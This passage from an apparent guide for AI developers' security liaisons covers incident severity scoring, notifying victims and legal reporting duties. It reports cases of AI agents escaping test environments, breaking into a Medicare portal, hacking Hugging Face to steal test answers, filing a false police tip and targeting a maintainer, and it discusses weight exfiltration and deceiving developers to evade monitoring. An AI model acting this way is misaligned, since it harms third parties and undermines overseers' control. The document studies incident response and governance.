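An average of this kind can hide the most important fact about an incident. Suppose a developer gives 40 percent of the weight to what the agent did, 30 percent to outside effect, 15 percent to repetition and 15 percent to the chance of recurrence. The visa case, with scores of 40, 10, 80 and 60, comes to 0.40 × 40 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.15 × 60 = 40. Now suppose another agent starts copying the developer's model weights, the files that make up the model, to a rented server, but engineers cut it off within a minute and fix the cause.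 That incident scores 100 for the action and zero for everything else, which also comes to 40, although almost nobody would want the same response to both.

The weights and scores here are invented, but any weighted average has this problem. The usual fix is a short list of events that get the highest severity rating whatever their score. Gomez and colleagues list three: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer.

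No official document specifies who may change a score. A workable rule is that anyone on duty may raise it alone, while lowering it takes a written reason and two people, one of them from outside the team whose agent or gateway failed. The affected party should be able to raise the effect score simply by reporting more damage. The rule will produce some false alarms, and if there are too many, people will start to ignore the scores. A fixed review after 24 hours, at which two people can lower the score if the facts allow, reduces that risk. Earlier scores should stay in the record, because a later investigator will want to know what people believed at the time.

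### Four times to write down

The record needs at least four times: when the event occurred, when someone detected it, when someone understood what it was, and when the affected party received notice. Each should include the time zone and whether it comes from a log or from memory. A prolonged event needs a start time and an end time.

Recording separate times for an event, its detection and the notice to those affected shows where a delay arose. At least four months passed between the first visa application and the notice to officials. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring would have helped far more than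 faster telephone calls.

The time at which someone understood the event is the one people most often leave out and the hardest to reconstruct. An engineer may see a strange log entry on Tuesday and realise only on Friday that it shows a login to someone else's server. A legal deadline may run from either day, so the liaison should record who concluded that the event met a definition, and when.

### Do escalation criteria catch real incidents?

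Gomez and colleagues built a set of criteria for judging incidents and applied it to ten documented cases. They started with 27 candidate factors from AI regulation, incident databases and other industries, and reduced them to eight criteria in a fixed order. The first four are whether AI was a cause, whether the subject is out of scope, whether the event is on the always-escalate list and whether it shares a root cause with earlier events. The last four are the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible harm in other countries and whether a near-miss has revealed a weakness that others share.

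For each incident, the researchers worked out whether the criteria would have triggered, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied the facts to see when the answer changed. Five incidents came out as "escalate", meaning they needed international coordination. Two came out as "alert", meaning they called for sharing information or lending support, and three as "discard", meaning they needed no international response.

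The criteria worked well on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. They worked less well on harm that builds up. For example, users of xAI's Grok model produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but escalation required a 4. The case escalated only because the researchers assessed the images as a group. Even that took some judgement, since they also report that the case did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm.

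The criteria excluded one case that ought to worry a liaison, in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case was dropped at the first step because AI might have helped to detect the danger but had not caused it. That is defensible as classification. But a developer that holds evidence of a planned attack has an urgent reason to alert somebody, and whether AI caused the danger should never be the test for doing so.

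The study works carefully through ten incidents but does not measure how accurate the criteria are. The same team designed and applied the criteria, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. All ten incidents were already notable, so the results give little indication of how many false alarms the criteria would raise in everyday use. Only one incident involved loss of control. In that case, which the team classified as an alert, a coding agent had researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

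The finding about accumulation is the most useful one for a small team. Before closing a minor event, the liaison should search the log for others with the same cause and score any it finds together with the new one as a single case. EU rules already require financial firms to do this with related computer incidents. A single incomplete visa application in May would have scored low under almost any scheme. If someone had caught and logged it, the first application in August would have shown that the problem was recurring before the 18 that followed.

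### Incidents as broken safety claims

Gomez and colleagues also criticise legal definitions that mostly require confirmed harm, such as those in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. A developer may see its model help with a weapon and never learn what the user did next. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a definition that doesn't depend on harm. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Its broad claims would rest on narrower ones, which would rest on evidence such as test results. An incident would be any event that weakens one of these claims.

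Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that its model can't meaningfully help someone without cyber expertise to attack critical infrastructure. The developer then discovers that the model is guiding a user step by step through an attack on an electricity substation. This casts doubt on the claim whether or not the attack causes a power cut, and the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after the discovery. There would be named points of contact on both sides. The first notice would briefly describe the events, their effects and the measures taken so far.

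Ortega borrows the logic from other dangerous industries. US nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and must report safety system failures even when no accident was close. In 2024 one operator notified the regulator because a secondary containment building had been nonfunctional for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor was about to melt down. Laboratories must report the escape of certain genetically engineered organisms within 24 hours, whether or not anyone falls ill.

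He also argues that his definition is easier for staff to apply at night than the OECD's, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. If a model is about to amplify a flood of traffic against a water treatment plant, the staff on duty may not know what could plausibly follow. With a national security case, experts have worked out much of that before the model is released.

That is a real advantage, but the definition is less clear than it looks. Under a literal reading, an event *E* weakens a claim *C* if it makes the claim even slightly less probable, *P*(*C* | *E*) < *P*(*C*), so most successful attempts to trick a model would qualify. The definition needs a threshold, but Ortega leaves the standard of evidence for later work. He also concedes that developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, since an event can't weaken a claim that isn't in the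 document. To counter this, he suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims.

Ortega's definition also leaves out some events that narrower definitions cover. The substation example is not a control incident, because a person directed the model, so the October 2026 guidance would not cover it, but Ortega's definition would. The visa applications are a control incident under the guidance, but they happened during a developer's own testing, and Ortega's proposal applies only to models already released to the public. He notes that developers could in principle also write the same kind of document for internal use. Even then, the visa applications would count only if the document contained a suitable claim, for example that a model under test can't act on outside websites without permission.

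A developer can use part of the idea without a new law. It can list the safety claims it has made about each model, tell its duty staff to open a file whenever an event contradicts one, and then use the official definitions to label the event. The 24-hour limit would have helped less in the visa case, because it runs from discovery and Ortega sets aside the question of how hard developers should look for incidents.

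## Telling the people and organisations affected, and the public

Once the liaison has provisionally classified an event, they next contact the people and organisations it affected. Of the ten key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties and practice 10 is to share information publicly. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists both under the final stage, "Report", which follows "Recover". But the agencies want organisations to apply the practices throughout an incident, so the liaison should not wait until the agent is safely running again before contacting anyone. The agencies also say a developer should "notify" government but "coordinate" with affected parties, and the second verb suggests a continuing exchange.

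Whether some of the practices apply may depend on the incident's severity. There is no official severity scale, so a developer largely decides for itself how much to tell the victim of a minor incident. Developers faced that decision several times in 2026, and in two cases the dates show fairly clearly how long each step took.

### Australia's Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. They give these intervals:

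| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | At most 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia (10 September) | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the moment staff at Services Australia saw it (11 September) | 35½ hours |
| From then until they confirmed the flaw in the portal (15 September) | 4 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and national cyber officials knew | 9 days |

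The first delay was in detecting the breach. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the discovery after the Hugging Face incident in July.

The second delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team already knew. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

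OpenAI then chose a poor route, emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am Australian eastern time (9.42 am the previous day in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based) and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff found it the following afternoon in a daily sweep of the inbox, and after the weekend they began checking whether the vulnerability was real. This was a sensible way to handle a researcher's bug report, but it was slow for a break-in that had already happened. The agency's security operations centre worked around the clock, so a telephone call might have reached an analyst that night.

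The email's contents were better than its delivery. OpenAI described the kinds of files the model had read and disclosed that the model had created a small test file on the server. It reported finding no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. The company also offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public at the UN General Assembly on 23 September, 13 days after the email. He said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also called the hack "unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). After OpenAI apologised, he said the company had been "very constructive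 and open" since the breach came to light (Xinhua, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*). OpenAI promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had mishandled the breach (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

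The Australian government was responsible for part of the delay, because news of the email took nine days to reach the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI could have avoided most of that wait by sending the national cyber officials a copy.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026) together report that the model was Claude Haiku 4.5, that it used a police site for unsolved murders, and that the tip was marked as spam.

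Anthropic detected the tip in late September, after about two months, and told the police in early October, between a few days and two and a half weeks later. The police called the combined delay "unacceptable". Developers tend to count from the day they discovered an event, while affected parties count from the day it happened. A liaison who begins with "we contacted you within a week" is therefore likely to annoy someone who has had a false record on file since the summer.

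Even a week is a long time to leave a false homicide tip uncorrected, because a detective could act on it any day. Police need the exact text, the time it was submitted and any reference number so that they can withdraw the tip and find out whether anyone passed it on. If the tip names a real person, that person is also an affected party. The police should decide how to approach them, because a call from an AI company could disturb an investigation.

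### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, an open platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and allowed an outside investigation. Fischer and Presta cite this as a sign that frontier developers are governing themselves more. They don't give dates for when OpenAI detected the hack or first contacted Hugging Face, so readers can't tell whether detection or notification took longer. They also don't quote Hugging Face, so readers can't tell what it thought of how the incident was handled.

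A detailed public report may leave other audiences unsatisfied. OpenAI also reported the hack to the EU AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether the law required a report. A regulator wants to know whether the developer met its duties, while Hugging Face would have needed to know which of its machines to rebuild.

The incident also prompted the search that uncovered the Medicare breach. A developer that finds one victim should check its earlier runs for others.

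### Finding everyone the agent touched

To find who was affected, engineers start with the developer's logs. They list every outside address, account and web form the agent contacted, and sort them by whether the agent tried and failed to get in, got in, or changed something. The liaison can start calling as soon as the first entry looks reliable.

The target of a failed attempt should also get a notice, though usually a less urgent one. The developer sees only its own side of the attempt, and the target's logs may show something different. Before it turned to Medicare, the OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) names the institute among four public bodies involved, along with Services Australia, the Victorian Department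 of Health and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau.

Next, the liaison has to find the organisation behind each address. Registration records for a web domain often show only a privacy service, and an IP address often leads to a cloud provider rather than the company renting the machine. The provider can work out which customer was using the address at the time. It may refuse to name the customer but can usually forward a message. If that fails, the national cyber agency or the sector's ISAC may recognise the system from a description.

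An incident on one machine can affect the company that owns the data, the contractor that runs the server, and the people whose records are on it. The liaison should first call the organisation that can change the passwords. That organisation knows its own contracts and customers, and is normally better placed to tell those customers than a developer they have never heard of.

### Reaching someone who can act

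A notice counts as delivered only when someone who can act on it has confirmed that they understand it. By that rule, OpenAI's email of 10 September was not delivered until the afternoon of the 11th at the earliest. The liaison should set a time limit for confirmation, perhaps 30 minutes after sending for a live intrusion and four hours for one that has ended, after which somebody tries the next contact route.

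The liaison telephones first, then sends a written notice. If the contact register has no entry for the organisation, the liaison can look on its website for security.txt, a standard file for publishing a security contact. Small organisations may have no security staff, but a water company has control room staff who answer the telephone at night, and a hospital has a duty manager, and they know how to wake someone who can read server logs.

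The right person to tell also depends on what the agent did. It is a network administrator for an unauthorised login, the unit that handles tips for a false tip, and the bank's fraud desk for an unauthorised payment. The fraud desk may be able to stop the payment if the call comes soon enough. An organisation's general security address may be the wrong place to report a false tip or an unauthorised payment.

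If the organisation has an AI vendor or a managed security provider, that firm can help the liaison find the right person to tell. But the firm shouldn't be the only one notified, even if it is easier to reach, since it may have its own reasons to play down the event.

### Proving that the message is genuine

Calling the developer's published number should settle most doubts about whether a notice is fraudulent. The liaison can help by including a reference number that the security desk will recognise, and by telling the recipient to call before acting on anything else in the notice.

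The developer should not use the notice to ask for passwords, network diagrams or anything else a fraudster would want. It should also leave out login links and attachments. It can hand over any logs after the call-back.

Quoting details from the recipient's own server, such as the exact second of the login, helps the administrator find the right log entry. But it is weak proof of the liaison's identity, because the intruder would know those details too. If the recipient may want an agency or an ISAC to vouch for the developer, the liaison should request that help at the same time as making the first call, because an agency may take hours to respond.

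### What the first notice needs

The first notice should be short enough to read on a telephone at night. It needs seven things:

- what the agent did and when, with the time zone
- the addresses and accounts it used
- the systems and data it touched, as far as the developer knows
- whether it has stopped, and how the developer knows that
- what the recipient should check or change now
- what evidence the developer is keeping, and what the recipient should keep
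- a contact who answers.

"Not known yet" is an acceptable entry for most of these, but not for the contact, because without one the notice would alarm recipients and give them no one to ask about it.

Here is an invented notice for the water company whose server an agent entered on a Thursday night:

> **Subject: Our AI agent logged in to your maintenance server without permission**
>
> At 23:14 UTC on Thursday 5 November, an AI agent under test at Example AI logged in to your server maintenance.example.org. It used the account "scheduler" and came from the address 192.0.2.14. It had found the password in public code, so other people may have it too.
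>
> The agent opened your November maintenance schedule. We have checked about half of our logs. So far they show no changes to your files and no connection to your other machines.
>
> We stopped the agent at 23:25 UTC and cut the test off from the internet.
>
> Please change the "scheduler" password now. Then check whether it works on any system that controls pumps or valves, and search your logs for the address above from Monday 2 November onwards.
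>
> We are keeping all records of the test. Please keep your server logs, including any that your system normally deletes.
>
> Before you act, please call the security desk number on our website and quote W-17. Someone will answer at any hour. Our next update will come at 08:00 UTC, even if we have nothing new.
>
> Dana Reyes, security liaison, Example AI

The subject line calls the event an unauthorised login, so nobody should mistake the message for a bug report. The second paragraph states how much of the log the developer has read. Without that, "no evidence of changes" could mean that engineers searched everything and found nothing, or that they haven't looked. The notice includes no theory of the cause and no reassurance about how serious the event is, which the water company can judge better than the developer. An apology can go in the telephone call or a later message, once a lawyer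 has seen the wording.

If the test ran on rented cloud machines, another customer may have one of its IP addresses a week later. Giving the test dates with each address keeps the recipient from blocking or accusing a stranger.

### Keeping them informed

The second message matters almost as much as the first, because part of the first will probably be wrong. In September 2026 CISA, the FBI and partners abroad published guidance on what service providers should say during outages. Hale (2026), in *Effective Communications Key to Handling Services Issues*, summarises its aim as clear, timely and accurate messages that suit their audience, while respecting operational security, police work and containment. The guidance concerns outages from any cause, including equipment failure and bad weather, so it doesn't cover how an AI developer should explain an agent's behaviour. But its premise that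 uncertainty at one organisation can spread to others that depend on it applies here too. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on best practices for service providers when communicating under pressure* (2026) adds that good communication preserves credibility and supports the response.

A fixed schedule is the simplest way to keep recipients informed. The liaison might send an update every 12 hours for the first two days, then weekly until the investigation closes. Each update should begin with what has changed, because recipients who have to compare emails to find a change are likely to stop trusting them. If the developer said on Friday that the agent had opened one file and finds on Sunday that it had opened 40, the Sunday message should give both numbers and call the change a correction.

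The liaison also has to pass information from the affected organisations to the developer's engineers. If the water company's logs show a second login that the engineers missed, the liaison needs to tell them the same hour. The last message should state what the developer concluded, how long it will keep the logs, and whom to contact if something turns up later.

### When to tell the public

OpenAI's mistake in Australia was to wait for a complete investigation before telling the agency that owned the portal. The dangers of premature disclosure don't justify such a delay, because they come almost entirely from publication. If OpenAI had announced on 12 August that a Medicare portal had a security flaw, anyone with the skill could have looked for it before Services Australia had a chance to fix it. A private call that day would have carried little of that risk and would have let the agency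 start repairs four weeks earlier. A company should therefore call the affected party immediately, even if it takes days or weeks to decide whether to publish.

There are still good reasons to publish early. Other organisations may have the same flaw or exposed password, and can check only if they hear about it. Early publication also helps when the developer doesn't know whom to call. Some researchers suspect there are hundreds or thousands of undiscovered escapes. If they are right, many victims are not on any developer's list. A public notice with addresses and dates would let the victims' administrators search their logs.

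But early reports are often wrong, and a public error is harder to correct than a private one because newspapers and other companies will have repeated it. Describing how the attack worked may help attackers while the flaw is still open. Publication can also disrupt a police investigation.

Companies also have less respectable reasons for delay. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. That doesn't show when the three companies heard. But once a reporter has the story, the developer no longer controls the timing, and it will be hard to regain the trust of an affected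 party that learns of its own breach from a newspaper.

Affected parties can have mixed motives too. The Australian documents show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. An agency may need a few days to repair a portal, and it may also want time to prepare for embarrassing questions. A developer should allow time for the repair, but should not delay the announcement further just so the agency can prepare for questions.

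One workable arrangement is for the developer to publish two notices. The first briefly gives the dates when an agent reached outside systems, the addresses it came from, and the checks administrators should make. It omits the method and the names of victims who haven't agreed to be named. The developer agrees the date of this notice with the affected party, for example seven days after the first call, and postpones it only for a written reason, such as a flaw that is still open. The second notice is the full account, including the method once the makers of the affected software have fixed the flaw. The first notice should go out immediately if an agent is still active or the developer can't reach people who need to protect themselves.

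Both notices should separate what the developer has confirmed from what it suspects, and corrections should go on the same page as the original. The affected party should see each notice before publication so that it can catch errors and prepare its staff, and it should be free to publish first. The developer should not make its help conditional on the affected party's silence, because that would exploit the emergency to protect the developer.

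### Whom the October guidance serves

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. He works in the security industry, which sells services to such victims, so he has a commercial interest in the gap he describes. The text of the guidance still supports a good part of his criticism.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and add only that the practices may also suit companies that deploy them. The detailed advice on technical controls covers the developer's own environment, including which tools an agent may use, how it reaches the network and how staff can shut it down. Johnson describes the document as the federal government's most detailed guidance so far on securing the environments in which developers test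 models. It is not written for a hospital that finds an agent in its records system, and the hospital cannot require developers to follow the practices because they are voluntary.

The agencies did consider victims, so the criticism goes too far if it means they forgot them. They devoted a key practice to affected parties and also gave them inbound reporting channels. Good containment also protects potential victims better than any notice could, because it stops an agent from reaching a portal and causing damage that needs repair. An organisation that suffers an intrusion can already use NIST's general guide to incident response, which applies whether the intruder was a criminal or an AI agent.

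That general guide doesn't solve the problem specific to these cases, where a developer holds the best evidence but has no contract with the victim. Services Australia could examine its own server, but only OpenAI could say what the agent had been asked to do and where else it had gone. NIST's planned work on responsibilities covers developers, deployers and users, but Services Australia and the Philadelphia police were none of these in their own incidents. Until official guidance covers such organisations, an operator can turn the seven items of the first notice into questions for any developer that calls, and keep them in its response plan.

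## Reporting to authorities: what, to whom and by when

Once the liaison has notified the people whose systems the agent touched, who need to make repairs, the next job is to work out which authorities the event concerns and when each notice is due. An authority may be able to fine a company that reports late, and its deadline may start running before anyone at the company has looked it up.

A developer in the United States has few binding reporting duties. According to Fischer and Presta, no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has escaped. The existing duties come from individual states, the EU, and older rules on infrastructure and listed companies, written mostly with human attackers in mind.

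### The main regimes

| Regime | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Recipient | Deadline | What starts the clock | Legal force on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires death, injury or very large damage | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger to life, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovery | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
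| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | A state office, in New York within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Knowledge of the incident; it is safest to assume that reasonable belief is enough | Enacted, but not binding until the beginning of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No fixed moment | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
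| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed its safety and security chapter | As above, and it expressly includes serious cybersecurity breaches | EU AI Office | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Awareness that the model was involved | Voluntary; signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act |
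| EU, NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large operators in listed sectors | A "significant incident": severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others, whether actual or possible | The national cyber response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | Awareness of the significant incident | Binding through each country's own law |
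| US, CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure operators within its scope | A qualifying cyber incident, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | Reasonable belief that the incident occurred; the payment | Not yet binding, because there is no final rule |
| US, SEC rule | Companies listed in the United States | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission, in a public filing | Four business days | The company's decision that the incident is material | Binding since December 2023 |
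| White House statement of 9 October 2026 | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models" | Not named | "Immediately" | Not stated | A demand with no stated legal basis |
| Key practice 9, "Notify Government" | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Incidents in which an AI system does not act as intended or authorised | US government | None that binds | None that binds | Voluntary |

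One incident can require several organisations to report. If a Californian developer's AI agent breaks into a Belgian water company, the developer may have to report to the EU AI Office and to California, while the water company reports to the Belgian authorities under NIS2. Neither organisation's reporting replaces the other's, but the water company would struggle to write its report without information from the developer.

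The rules differ more in when the reporting period starts than in how long it lasts. Under the Code, it starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be months after the event. In the Medicare case, a five-day limit like the Code's would have required notice by 17 August at the latest, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, but it would not have sped up detection. All these rules reward a company for quickly reporting what it knows, but under none of them does the reporting period start for a company that never checks its logs.

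The SEC's deadline depends on the company's own decision, so the rule requires the company to make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after it discovers the incident. The rule covers incidents that endanger the listed company's own systems or the information on them. A developer whose agent leaves its test environment and damages only a third party's server may therefore have nothing to file, though the third party may have to file if it is listed. The US Attorney General can postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

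The EU's Code deserves more attention from a liaison than most voluntary documents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter that contains the incident rules, and Meta declined. The Act doesn't list cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The European Commission has said that they count, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding either. A signatory that ignores the five-day limit can argue that the Act never required a report, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

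The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022 but does not yet bind anyone. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, then a target of May 2026. Mascellino reported that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

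The rule could cover 316,000 organisations, according to an estimate quoted by Poireault (2026) in *US*, a magazine feature on the coming rules. The 2024 draft covers any organisation in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too big to count as a small business, plus some in listed categories, such as hospitals. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so a large AI developer could itself be covered. Organisations would have to keep logs, messages and other records of a reported incident for two years, and CISA could issue subpoenas to those that fail to report. An operator's liaison can prepare for most of this now, because the statute sets the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines and only the scope and details depend on the rule.

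### "Not optional": the White House demand

On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its account of the visa applications and other incidents, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force sent Axios a statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full. The leaders said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and put right any harm, and called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". They said companies must also cooperate with federal and state law enforcement and install safeguards against a repeat. Until then, the administration's approach had been voluntary, at least in name.

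The statement includes no penalty for a company that fails to report and no way to detect the failure, as Curi and colleagues noted. Other gaps matter just as much to someone who has to comply. The statement doesn't define an incident, so a literal reader would have to report every harmful answer from a chatbot. It also doesn't specify where to send reports or how many hours "immediately" allows. It cites no law, and although the White House can direct federal agencies, a press statement doesn't create a legal duty for a private company.

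The demand also came soon after the administration's very different plan. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the new framework for advanced AI had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release, a category that includes the Hugging Face hack.

On 15 October the Force held its first official meeting and assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to build a reporting system. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. The next day, as Hoefer recounts, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices, including the one on notifying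 government. Within a week, one part of the government had called notification compulsory and another had recommended it.

Michael's process still did not exist a month later, when the Force met again on 12 November and he discussed progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says the members discussed possible approaches but adopted none. The 120 days that began with the first meeting end on 12 February 2027, so a liaison should expect a proposal around then and plan without one until it comes.

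Ignoring the demand would still be risky. Michael said he would use a range of executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, in an interview described in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Force's leaders also include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies under its existing powers. A developer that hides an incident may therefore face consequences largely unrelated to reporting law.

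In practice, the developer should send a short notice on the day it understands what happened. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on Thursday 8 October and the Force the next day. Until there is an official channel, the liaison can send the same text to the Force and to CAISSI and record when each confirmed receipt. The liaison should state in the notice that it is voluntary, or cite the duty that requires it, to avoid later disputes about what kind of document it was.

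### How California's threshold excluded the Hugging Face hack

OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test they were taking. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53, the state's law covering frontier AI incidents.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

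- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

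Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the deception clause might apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine each of its conditions. The agents got around restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. This may have been deception, but they may simply have used every means available, and it was not public at the time whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exclusion for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking skills within a closed environment. The hardest condition is the increase in catastrophic risk, since the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which is far from an attack that kills 50 people.

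Requiring all three conditions to be met excludes more incidents than it seems to. Suppose a lawyer thinks each condition is 60 percent likely to be met and treats them as independent. The chance that the incident is reportable is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. The same clause would be hard to apply to the visa applications or the Medicare breach. Fischer and Presta conclude that no known escape has clearly met the definition. The New York and Illinois laws share that definition, so although they will require reports sooner from January, they will cover the same very few events.

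OpenAI may have gone beyond its legal duty when it notified the EU authorities about the hack, because the attack doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of harm in the AI Act. The notice still led to an investigation, so a company that reports voluntarily should have its evidence ready when it sends the initial notice.

### The dispute over lower thresholds

Arnold and Llerena object to the high bar, and also to making reporting depend on findings that require an investigation, such as whether an agent was deceptive or whether an event reveals a greater risk. Under such a rule, the authority gets no information until the company has reached the conclusion that the report was supposed to help others reach. Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty on what others are likely to learn from a report. An event would count if it was unexpected, if it revealed advanced abilities in fields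 such as biology or hacking, or if it showed that a safety measure had failed. Theft of a model or loss of control over one would count even if nobody was harmed.

The Hugging Face hack and Monday's blocked attempt in the invented case of the water company are both easy cases under that test. Arnold and Llerena would also extend reporting to models that developers use only internally, which a law covering only released products would miss. Those are usually the most capable models, and testers may run them with fewer safeguards.

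The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad reporting duties bury serious cases under trivial ones. Whether that happens depends mainly on how much work each report makes for the people who receive it. Suppose ten developers each send 30 reports a week. If an official needs half an hour for each, the 300 reports take 150 hours, or about four people's work. If each needs a full day of follow-up, they take 2,400 hours, or 60 people's work. Those 60 people would cost $9 million a year at the $150,000 each assumed earlier for a liaison, which is nearly the whole budget of CAISSI. The Forum's warning is right for a system that demands a detailed, urgent report on every near-miss, but much less so for one that accepts a few lines and follows up on one case in 50.

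Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events and rapid notice only for the few severe ones. They would also let companies combine minor cases and leave out names. Where a fast report would interfere with containing an incident, the company could send a brief notice first and the details later. This answers much of the Forum's objection, because officials won't miss an emergency among near-misses if the near-misses arrive separately in a quarterly table. It does less to address the Forum's other concern, that companies will share less in voluntary exchanges once a description of an event can be used as evidence that they failed to meet a duty.

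A duty to report what a company finds could also discourage it from looking. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this problem for risk assessments. If the duty arises only when a company makes an assessment, and no law sets a minimum for assessments, the company can avoid reporting by making fewer. They propose requiring that minimum. For escaped agents, an equivalent rule would require companies to review test logs at set intervals, which would probably have shortened the Medicare and Philadelphia delays more than any reporting deadline.

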